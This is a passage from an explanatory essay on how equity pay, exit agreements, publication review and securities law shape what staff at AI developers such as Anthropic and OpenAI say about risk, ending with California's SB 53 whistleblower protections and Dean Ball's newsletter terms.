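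A listing also brings in insider trading law, which forbids people to trade shares on important information that the public does not have. Even an engineer's knowledge of what a model can do may count as such information, according to AskFuzz's *anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post ipo*, which draws on a Reuters report. A US rule, 10b5-1, lets insiders sell under a plan they adopt in advance, with a waiting period before the first sale. A conscientious evaluator who discovers that a model is dangerous may want to sell their shares before recommending a delay, but cannot lawfully decide to sell at that point. They must have arranged the sale before learning anything worrying.

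Google DeepMind's staff are in a different position because its parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004 and earns most of its money from other businesses. A decision about one AI model would normally move Alphabet's shares much less than Anthropic's. Alphabet also holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so its shareholders have a small interest in a competitor's success.

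### What advice can cost

In a hypothetical case, an employee with $2 million in equity advises the company to delay a new model. The delay would lead investors to cut the company's valuation by 20%, so the employee would lose $400,000 if the company followed the advice. A colleague with the same expertise, a cash salary and no equity would lose nothing by giving the same advice.

The employee's advice is usually only one of several influences on the decision. If it has a one in ten chance of bringing about the delay, its expected cost is a tenth of $400,000, or $40,000. The conflict therefore grows with both a person's influence and their holding, and senior executives usually have more of each.

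Equity can also give its holder a reason for caution. Suppose that releasing the model on time might cause an accident that would cut the valuation by 60%, which is $1.2 million of this holding. An employee who considered only the money would support the delay if the chance of the accident were above one in three, since a third of $1.2 million is $400,000, the amount the employee would lose from the delay. A responsible person would support the delay at a much lower chance, because the accident would harm other people as well as shareholders. The employee's equity can lose at most $2 million, no matter how many people the accident hurts.

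The example assumes that investors dislike delay, but the best recent case doesn't clearly support this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* classed the delay as neutral news and listed revenue growth, expected inclusion in share indexes and a wider recovery in AI stocks among the reasons for the rise. Investors evidently tolerated a six-week delay, but they might react differently to an open-ended halt. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's pre-listing filing with US regulators, reports that the company expects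 to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Shareholders who believe this would have good reason to sell if Anthropic stopped.

The colleague with the cash salary still has something to lose. Managers may resent the advice and pass the person over for promotion, and advice to stop building such models altogether could end the job. Even a highly paid employee may worry about this. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers said that clients with a lot of equity ask surprisingly often what would happen if their good fortune ended.

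Commercial pressure also reaches staff through their instructions, including evaluators who own no shares. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Brockman told OpenAI's employees in an early December memo that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business figures and that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months.

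### Paying evaluators in cash

In *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2024) argued that nearly all staff at AI developers, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, receive a substantial part of their pay in equity. That equity, he wrote, will probably lose value if the company stops building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger risks losing huge sums by doing so. He proposed that companies avoid this by paying them in cash.

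One commenter, who ended up supporting the proposal, gave the best argument against it. Colleagues may take a call to halt more seriously if they can see that the evaluators own shares and are giving up money too. The rest of the staff might also see evaluators on special terms as outsiders and feel less loyalty to them. Another participant replied that a company should estimate the risk objectively and act on the estimate, preferably in ways it had decided beforehand, and that its risk management has already failed if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. The commenter agreed, but did not expect developers to have risk management that good.

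Their disagreement is about what is more likely to go wrong. Cash pay helps if the main danger is that evaluators will talk themselves out of raising the alarm, but it does little, and might make matters slightly worse, if the main danger is that everyone else will ignore the alarm. The commenter thought ordinary equity would be quite a good arrangement for fully incorruptible evaluators, but still preferred cash given how developers work.

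Cost was another objection. One participant estimated that the large developers paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity for a thousand people would therefore take roughly $600 million a year in cash. Others pointed out that only a small fraction of the staff work on evaluations. The objection is now much weaker, at least for Anthropic, which had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The blog post *Startup Equity* suggests that companies could generally sell the stock they would have granted and use the proceeds to pay staff market rates. A listed company can do this easily.

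Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Managers usually make the final decision, and other engineers supply much of the evidence. A narrow definition would let the most powerful people keep their shares, while a broad one would cover much of the company. Moving into or out of an evaluation job would also be more awkward if it changed how people were paid. One commenter would have preferred all technical and policy staff to hold no ordinary equity, and suggested "windfall equity" that pays out only if AI safely brings the world enormous benefits. This would reward the right outcome, but somebody would have to judge whether it had happened, perhaps decades later.

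In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it intends the trust that elects most of its directors to be a body of "financially disinterested trustees". But Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people with large holdings in Anthropic can outvote people it chose partly because they have no financial stake.

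### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

In a 2025 comment under the essay on joining Anthropic, Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity. Scholl thought that someone whose work includes judging Claude's character and written principles should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe. He would also have liked people with influence over risk assessment to sell their shares in other AI companies, but considered this less urgent because staff have far more influence over their own employer's value.

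Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and divided it into two problems. Equity may distort what a person believes, so that an evaluator sincerely concludes that a delay is unnecessary. It may also give the person a reason to act against the world's interest without changing their beliefs, so that an evaluator knows a delay is necessary but still prefers the money. He added that people without equity can have similar biases, because an employee may not want to risk a cash salary by annoying people.

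He nevertheless accepted the shares for the time being, because the sum was too large to turn down casually and partly because of how much he could give away. He also wanted security, freedom to choose his next job, and money for his own projects, to help his family and perhaps to raise children. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He would keep thinking about it, and would sell or give up the equity if his role or the situation changed enough.

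Carlsmith was also unsure what general rule he would be promoting if he refused equity. Developers could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash but keep their total pay level with that of their colleagues. If developers did neither, refusing equity would mean a large voluntary pay cut for safety staff. Carlsmith thought that many strong researchers are interested in safety but also care about money, and that some of them would work on making models more powerful if safety jobs paid less. Scholl's proposal avoids this problem if the cash fully replaces the equity. An individual could still refuse equity before a company adopts such a policy, but would lose its full value.

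Another Anthropic employee with equity made a stronger claim, saying they had advocated internally for things that would cost the company money and had not noticed their shares affecting their judgment at all. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, so failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect such an influence, but remained confident that equity accounted for a tiny part of their bias.

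The reply is strongest against the first of Carlsmith's two problems, because people can often tell when they are tempted to do something they believe is wrong. They are much less able to notice that a belief has become more convenient, because it feels like any other belief. Another commenter thought unnoticed bias of this kind especially likely with AI, because nobody can measure the risk well and it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision endangers everyone, so even honourable people can rationalise.

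There is some evidence that equity does not always keep employees quiet. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Two serving colleagues then publicly supported some of his claims (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

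These warnings from staff cannot have hurt Anthropic's shares very much, even though they came two months before a share sale and looked costly, because investors went on to value the company at $1.5 trillion. Telling the public that the whole industry is dangerous is also different from telling one's own managers that a particular model must be delayed. Scholl's argument concerns something closer to the second kind of advice, which the public seldom hears about.

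Commenters disagreed about whether owning shares makes a warning more credible. One argued that a call for caution means more when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Another replied that this works only inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that everyone's equity will lose value. Outsiders often cannot tell what is in a company's interest, and many believe that developers talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. A public warning is therefore probably more persuasive from someone who owns no shares. One reader thought this mattered more for Carlsmith than for most employees, because he might one day need people outside the company to trust him.

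### Giving shares away, selling them or refusing them

An employee in the same discussion had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. *'Voluntary, revocable'*, a Fortune article by Canelakes (2026), reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. The employee with the binding pledge said that the match covered up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later employee's.

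An employee who makes a binding pledge can no longer spend the money on themselves. But they may still care a great deal about the charities, and Anthropic pays its match in shares, so the amount the charities receive also rises and falls with the company. The losses below apply the 20% fall to the illustrative $2 million and ignore tax.

| Arrangement | Loss to the employee | Loss to the employee's chosen charities |
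|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the equity | $400,000 | None |
| Pledges a quarter, with a one-for-one match | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Pledges half, with a three-for-one match | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Pledges everything, with a three-for-one match on half | None | $1,000,000 |
| Has sold half and keeps the rest | $200,000 | None |
| Receives only cash | None | None |

An employee who gives everything away has no personal stake left, but a delay would still take $1 million from causes they care about, more than twice what a selfish colleague would lose. The programme may therefore strengthen a devoted donor's reason to keep the share price up, and that reason may be easier to act on because it looks like generosity. One participant in the discussion answered that there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world is destroyed before the money is spent. The argument is sound, but it only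 works on someone who already believes the danger is serious, and the bias affects that belief.

The founders' pledges are weaker. All seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have more power over the company's decisions than anybody else. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business pressure. Evaluators who believe him have less reason to fear for their jobs after giving unwelcome advice, but the promise does not protect the value of their shares.

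Selling shares removes the financial interest in those shares, but not in equity that has yet to vest or in shares of other AI companies. Carlsmith acknowledged that he would have a conflict even before he owned any Anthropic equity, because of what he would receive if he stayed. He already held shares in other AI companies when he joined, and although he has less influence over their price, a general slowdown in AI would hurt them too.

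Refusing equity altogether also removes the conflict of interest from unvested shares. The Anthropic employee who doubted that shares affected their judgment had seriously considered refusing them or committing them all to donations, mainly so that there would be one employee whom nobody could accuse of this bias. Someone who refuses equity gives up everything the money could have done, including for charity, and still depends on the company for a salary.

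### Colleagues and status

The same employee thought other pressures biased them far more than the prospect of losing money on shares. They had a secure, prestigious job and worked among people who shared certain views. They did not want to say something wrong or hurt people's feelings, and they enjoyed being among those who knew what was going on.

No study in this debate compares the two, so the claim rests on one person's account of their own mind, and the objection about unnoticed influences applies to it as well. The claim is still plausible. The National Academies committee said that rules focus on money because money is easier to measure, which leaves open whether other interests matter more. Status also attracts people to AI developers. A recruiter told Axios that researchers moved partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world". According to someone familiar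 with the matter, Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money and not for the company's mission. People who come for the mission are less likely to be swayed by the share price, but they may find it harder to accept evidence that the company is doing harm.

Carlsmith expected this kind of pressure. He thought that people easily affect the beliefs of those around them, and that a developer could be something of an echo chamber. He planned to stay in touch with people who hold different views, and was glad he had published many of his core beliefs before he joined. But he declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something from them. When he joined, he believed he was substantially more worried about AI escaping human control than the typical person at Anthropic. If he becomes less worried over the years, he and his readers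 will find it hard to tell whether good evidence or his colleagues' influence changed his mind.

Carlsmith's earlier writing at least lets others see any change in his views. Someone who joins without a published record has no such baseline. The problem also grows as more people make the same move. Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic had already attracted a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and that this could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company.

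Cash pay cannot solve this, partly because an evaluator's colleagues would still own shares. Suppose an evaluator without equity works closely with twenty people who each hold $2 million in shares. If the evaluator advises a delay that cuts the valuation by 20%, those colleagues lose $8 million between them, and the evaluator has to keep working with them. One commenter, responding to the argument that friends' beliefs are more compromising than equity, concluded that people at developers should both give up their equity and make an explicit plan for resisting their friends' opinions. That seems right. A company can change how it pays people much more easily than it can change whom they trust, so doubts about the size of the financial bias are a poor reason to leave it in place.

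### Evaluators, policy writers and forecasters

Scholl's proposal fits evaluators best. An evaluator advises on a particular model, and managers may act on the advice within days. The evaluator can therefore affect the company's value fairly directly, and because the advice may never be made public, outsiders have little chance to notice if it was too lenient. Carlsmith's work on Claude's principles is further removed from decisions to release models, but his opinion could still affect them.

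A policy writer affects the share price mostly through laws, and the direction of the effect is often hard to determine. A rule that slows every developer may reduce profits across the industry while helping the company best prepared to comply with it. Equity therefore encourages a policy writer to prefer rules that suit the employer, but not necessarily to oppose regulation. Anthropic itself has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Canelakes. A preference for rules that suit the employer is harder for readers to detect than plain opposition. A policy writer on a cash salary would not have this financial incentive but would still spend every day among people who see the company's side.

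The direction of a forecaster's bias is also uncertain. Predicting very rapid progress may excite investors, but predicting mass unemployment or catastrophe may bring on regulation that investors fear. The economists Korinek, Jones and Imas face the same uncertainty when they estimate how much work AI will replace. Decisions are seldom based on a forecast alone, so a forecaster usually has a weaker conflict of interest than an evaluator with the same shares. Forecasts can also be scored for accuracy. In the discussion of Scholl's proposal, someone suggested paying evaluators nothing until they had been proved right and then giving them a huge prize. Others replied that this would exclude anyone without another income and leave the rest open to financial pressure. But a prize for accuracy, paid on top of a salary, would suit forecasters much better than evaluators, whose warnings may prevent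 the event that would have proved them right.

When an AI developer goes public, what its forecasters know about its unreleased models may become inside information. An honest forecast based on that knowledge could move the share price, so a forecaster who holds shares could gain or lose money by publishing it. Paying forecasters in cash instead of shares would remove this personal stake, but the company would still have a legal reason to be careful about what it lets them publish.

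## Limits on what employees may publish

An AI developer's employees may be unable to publish their views even if they own no shares and don't care about their colleagues' opinions. Four separate limits can stop them, and readers usually cannot tell from an employee's silence alone which limit caused it.

### Four limits

Confidentiality is a duty not to reveal information that belongs to the employer, such as an unreleased model's test results. It covers facts but not opinions. Employees accept this duty when they join, and it normally continues after they leave. The employer can lift it by approving a release, and some laws override it for reports to the authorities.

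Publication review goes further than confidentiality. The employer reads a paper or article before it appears and may delay, change or block it, even if it contains no secrets. Only the employer can waive this right. It ends when the employee leaves, but confidentiality still covers any company data in the unpublished work.

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, including criticism that is true and rests on public information. Developers have mostly asked for one when people leave, in return for severance pay or as a condition of keeping their equity. An employee can refuse to sign and lose the severance pay or equity, and the company can release people who have signed.

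Self-restraint is an employee's choice not to publish something that no rule forbids. Employees may fear losing a promotion, want to spare their colleagues, or dislike being wrong in public. Only the employee can lift this limit, but an employer can make that easier by keeping and promoting staff who criticise the company.

Suppose a forecaster at a developer concludes from public data that AI will replace most programmers within two years, and thinks the employer is behaving badly about it. Confidentiality would not prevent the forecaster from writing an article about this, because the data are public, but a company reviewer could block it. A forecaster who had left and signed a non-disparagement agreement could publish the prediction but not the criticism. A forecaster who expected the reviewer to object might never write the article, even though the company had not blocked anything.

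### Kokotajlo's missing sequel

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, grew out of a workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank, where participants wrote short accounts of the future. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* on jasmi.news, that he then spent about half his time for two months turning his account into the forecast. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

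The essay held up well. In Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he reviews it year by year with the interviewer. He correctly predicted that by 2023 developers would spend over $100 million training a model and earn the money back, that they would later focus on letting models work longer before answering, and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He wrongly predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an end to the chip shortage in 2024.

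Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to his AI forecast that would cover 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him in 2022, and no sequel appeared while he worked there. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped him write one, attributes this to the job, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "was limited in his ability to speculate publicly" at OpenAI. Kokotajlo blames himself. In an introduction reposted by a forum user, Manuel, he writes that he had intended to keep predicting all the way to AGI but "chickened out and just published up till 2026".

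The two explanations mostly cover different years. Kokotajlo describes where he stopped in August 2021, about a year before OpenAI employed him, so the company cannot have caused him to stop there. Alexander describes 2022 to 2024. He had worked with Kokotajlo for months when he wrote, so he was in a good position to know, but he does not mention any draft that OpenAI refused.

Kokotajlo also told Sun that he wrote another scenario while he was at OpenAI but did not publish it. One idea he got from writing it was that once a company takes a clear lead, the companies a few months behind will start calling for regulation and transparency, because slowing the leader now benefits them. Nobody needs secret information to reach that conclusion, but it would have been awkward for an OpenAI policy employee to publish it when OpenAI was ahead.

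Daniel Kokotajlo could still discuss his forecasts in public while he worked at OpenAI. Around the end of 2022 he answered readers under *What 2026 Looks Like* and admitted that he had expected December's models to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use. In November 2023 he took part in a published discussion on LessWrong with the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil and expected AGI much sooner than either of them, so he could evidently give dates. But he did not publish a detailed story of how companies and governments would behave on the way to AGI, which is hard for an employee to write without seeming to describe the employer.

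Lack of time probably mattered too. The sequel took five people more than half a year of full-time work. Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could have forecast as well as he did in 2021, but were busy with their jobs at developers, nonprofits and universities.

Most likely, fear kept him from publishing in 2021, and his job kept him from publishing from 2022 to 2024 through some mixture of OpenAI's rules, lack of time and his own sense of what the company would accept. Even he might struggle to separate these. Someone who already hesitates to publish will hesitate more if an employer might object, so his two explanations, "chickened out" and "limited", may overlap.

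### OpenAI's exit agreement

Kokotajlo left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leaving freed him from publication review, but OpenAI then asked him to sign an exit agreement promising not to criticise the company or reveal the agreement itself. People who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put millions of dollars at risk, according to 80,000 Hours.

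OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019. The practice became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, wrote about it using details from Kokotajlo. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and the company promised not to take vested equity from anyone for refusing to sign. Kokotajlo made his choice before that promise, which explains why Transformer reported that he had given up equity while 80,000 Hours later described him as having risked it.

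The secrecy clause probably misled the public more than the ban on criticism did. Readers who know that a former employee has signed a non-disparagement agreement can discount that person's silence. But OpenAI's former staff could not mention their agreements, so anyone who noticed in 2023 that few of them criticised the company could reasonably have taken their silence as a good sign.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about these limits. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that the signatories asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. They accepted that companies should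 be able to protect trade secrets.

Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 with Alexander and three other co-authors. About a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks. It follows a developer called OpenBrain, invented to avoid singling out a real company, as it automates its own research. *AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI among the things that informed the scenario. His duty of confidentiality presumably outlasted the job, so he could use the judgment he had formed there but not publish the facts behind it.

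### Anthropic's exit agreements

Anthropic had used similar terms. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the company had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that routine use of these agreements conflicted with the company's mission and that the company had recently been removing them. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

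Habryka called the claim about unclear wording a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that his own agreement was explicit and said the company had since released him from it. Nanda's account deserves more weight than McCandlish's on this point, because Nanda was describing a contract he had signed.

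Anthropic's terms appear to have been less coercive than OpenAI's. Anthropic put them in severance agreements, so a person who refused would lose an extra payment, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose equity they had already earned. Both companies' terms misled outsiders in the same way. McCandlish said only that the change was recent, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic acted on principle or because of the scandal at OpenAI two months earlier.

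### Review of research at OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he thought important. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he attributes this to the company's prominence and the many angles from which it reviewed its output. He also wanted to be less biased. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, was sure that some bias had crept into his analysis, and thought the public was right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Another reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do, and he could not say which reason mattered most.

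Brundage's account of publication review is credible because he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules and still thought some limits were reasonable. He complained that the limits had become too restrictive for him. Review can become too restrictive even when no reviewer is hostile. If five departments each approve 90% of papers, and their objections are independent, only about 59% of papers pass all five.

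He accepted that he would lose some information about the newest models by leaving. He thought enough was public to justify urgent government action, and that some kinds of policy research were better done outside.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Ronnie Chatterji took over OpenAI's economists when Brundage left and reported to the global affairs chief, Chris Lehane. The economists studying AI's effect on jobs therefore worked under the executive in charge of lobbying.

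Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing findings that reflected badly on AI, and that at least two employees had left over it. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes the report. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote that his team was caught between doing rigorous research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

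Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message after Cunningham left. He did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but he argued that it is more than a research institution because it releases the technology its economists study, and that people therefore expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work helped the public understand the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

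Friedlander's reply does not answer the accusation, since a team can grow while its employer becomes choosier about what it publishes. Kwon's reply does offer a reason for being choosy. If a company warns that its product will destroy a profession, people may fairly ask what it intends to do about it. But a finding held back until the company has an answer may go unpublished for years, and employees and governments could use it in the meantime.

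The evidence against OpenAI is limited too. WIRED relied largely on anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a paper that the company blocked. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may be accurate, but readers would still need to know what else the team had found but not published.

Suppose a developer's economists study ten occupations, and AI raises pay by 2% in five of them and cuts it by 2% in the other five. If the company publishes only the five studies showing increases, every published paper is correct, but the average published effect is a 2% rise when the true average is zero. Readers could not detect this from the papers. Selective publication is therefore a more serious problem than poor research, which other economists can criticise.

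Cunningham moved to METR, which does not employ him to study OpenAI's private data on jobs. Any work he could not publish at OpenAI presumably remained with the company.

### What employees do say

Dario Amodei's repeated warnings that AI could automate much white-collar work give some support to Jack Clark's claim that Anthropic publishes even findings that are bad for AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when WIRED's report came out, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Whether or not he was right, publishing a finding that AI can replace office workers is a weak test of Anthropic's candour, because the finding is bad news for workers but also makes the product look powerful to customers. Publishing a finding that Claude saves businesses less money than they expect would be a much better test.

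Individual employees, especially machine-learning researchers, can be outspoken. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes largely permissive policies that let leading researchers post their views on X. She attributes this freedom to companies competing so hard for the best researchers that they cannot easily discipline them. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state AI laws to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

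By the autumn of 2026, 1,386 people had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. Her colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, wrote that he was quite unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects Wang's post and others from that period.

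These posts are compatible with what Brundage and Cunningham described. Korbak and Balesni gave opinions, which required neither company data nor a reviewer's approval. Cunningham's team produced findings from data that belonged to OpenAI. Developers seem to tolerate opinions, even alarming ones, much more readily than they release findings. This matters because outsiders already have many opinions about AI but cannot produce the findings themselves. The economists also have less bargaining power than the researchers Curi describes, since OpenAI can build its next model without them.

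### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Wang, Balesni and Korbak, had all posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

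The researchers called the stated reason a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three wrote that they had kept board members and senior executives informed of their outside contacts and had followed the working norms of the time.

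OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally kept employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* includes the full statement.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute, because the company holds the evidence. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that it might have good reasons that it cannot legally or ethically share. But OpenAI also wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, and it has faced the same accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board.

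Both accounts suggest that the dispute was over contact with outside organisations rather than the posts on X. Many other employees had criticised AI companies publicly and kept their jobs. The dismissals are therefore more likely to discourage staff from talking to evaluators such as METR, which depend on these conversations, than from posting alarming opinions. Wang thought that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, "without being told why".

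The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Vague confidentiality rules also lead employees to hold back information they may be allowed to share, because they do not know where the limits are. Anthropic's September agreement with METR is a better model because it expressly let employees share confidential information with the investigators.

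### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, and from using a contract or policy to stop them.

The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

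They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. In a case like the three researchers', if the report were protected, the company would have to produce in court the evidence it now keeps private.

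SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist, publishes an article or confides in METR. It excludes contractors, as well as most economists, policy writers and forecasters, whose jobs do not involve managing safety incidents. It does not restrict publication review. It also does not stop a developer from asking departing staff not to criticise the company in public, provided that the agreement leaves covered employees free to make the protected reports.

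The law would not have helped Cunningham, because it does not count job losses as a catastrophic risk. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, might have qualified for protection and could then have taken his fears about OpenAI to the attorney general, but the law would not have helped him publish a scenario. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job but protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking, and most of what worries AI researchers is legal.

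### Forecasts around a public listing

Employers cannot waive securities law, unlike the other limits. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company preparing to sell shares to the public must promote the offer to investors through its prospectus, the official document describing the offer. Regulators may treat other publicity as an illegal attempt to create demand. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing, and Google had to add the text to its filing.

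A forecast that AI will soon do most office work could look like such publicity if it came from a developer about to go public. The rules let a company that is not yet public go on releasing ordinary factual information about its business, but this exemption does not cover forward-looking statements such as forecasts.

Under the exemption, a statement counts as the company's own if the company authorised or approved it beforehand. Publication review therefore has a legal drawback, because approving an employee's forecast helps to make it the company's own. A cautious developer can respond by blocking forecasts or by leaving personal writing unreviewed, and Dean Ball has the second arrangement for his newsletter.

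The restrictions continue after the listing. Dealers must generally supply a prospectus for 25 days, which for Anthropic means until about mid-December 2026. The company can still make announcements in that period, and Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November. OpenAI's staff may spend a year or more being similarly cautious before their company lists.

Once a company is public, its statements also fall under the rules against misleading investors. A forecast may be fraudulent if the speaker does not believe it or if it conceals contrary results from inside the company, but an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not fraud. US law gives a listed company some protection for predictions that carry suitable warnings, but not for those it makes in connection with its initial public offering. Regulation FD bars senior officials from giving important information to selected investors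 before everyone else has it.

A forecaster at a publicly traded developer can avoid most of these problems by using only public information, but then loses the main advantage of working there. Alternatively, the company could release the underlying data to investors and the public at the same time, if it is willing to.

A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission. If a developer gives investors a description of its safety practices that an employee knows is false, the employee can report it, whatever the employment contract says. If the company shelved an economist's study of job losses, the economist would have nothing to report unless the study contradicted something the company had told investors.

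## Public commentary by people on a developer's payroll

Dean Ball's personal writing at OpenAI is not subject to the company's publication review, which was one of the reasons Miles Brundage left. Ball's published work since July 2026 gives a fair idea of how independent a commentator remains when the employer does not interfere with the text.

### The terms Ball announced

In his June announcement on Hyperdimensional, Ball said that OpenAI would not approve or edit the newsletter, his X posts or the book that Penguin Press plans to publish in 2027, and that he could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. He made exceptions for lawsuits involving OpenAI, future product releases and other confidential plans. The exception for lawsuits could be the most noticeable, because it may keep him from commenting on a case that other commentators are discussing.

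He also warned readers that his tone might change. He wrote that he had always matched it to his job, sounding different as a White House staffer than as a think-tank scholar, and would have to find out what suited his new role. He promised that these decisions would be his own. Adjusting one's own tone to a job is a form of self-restraint that no agreement with an employer can rule out.

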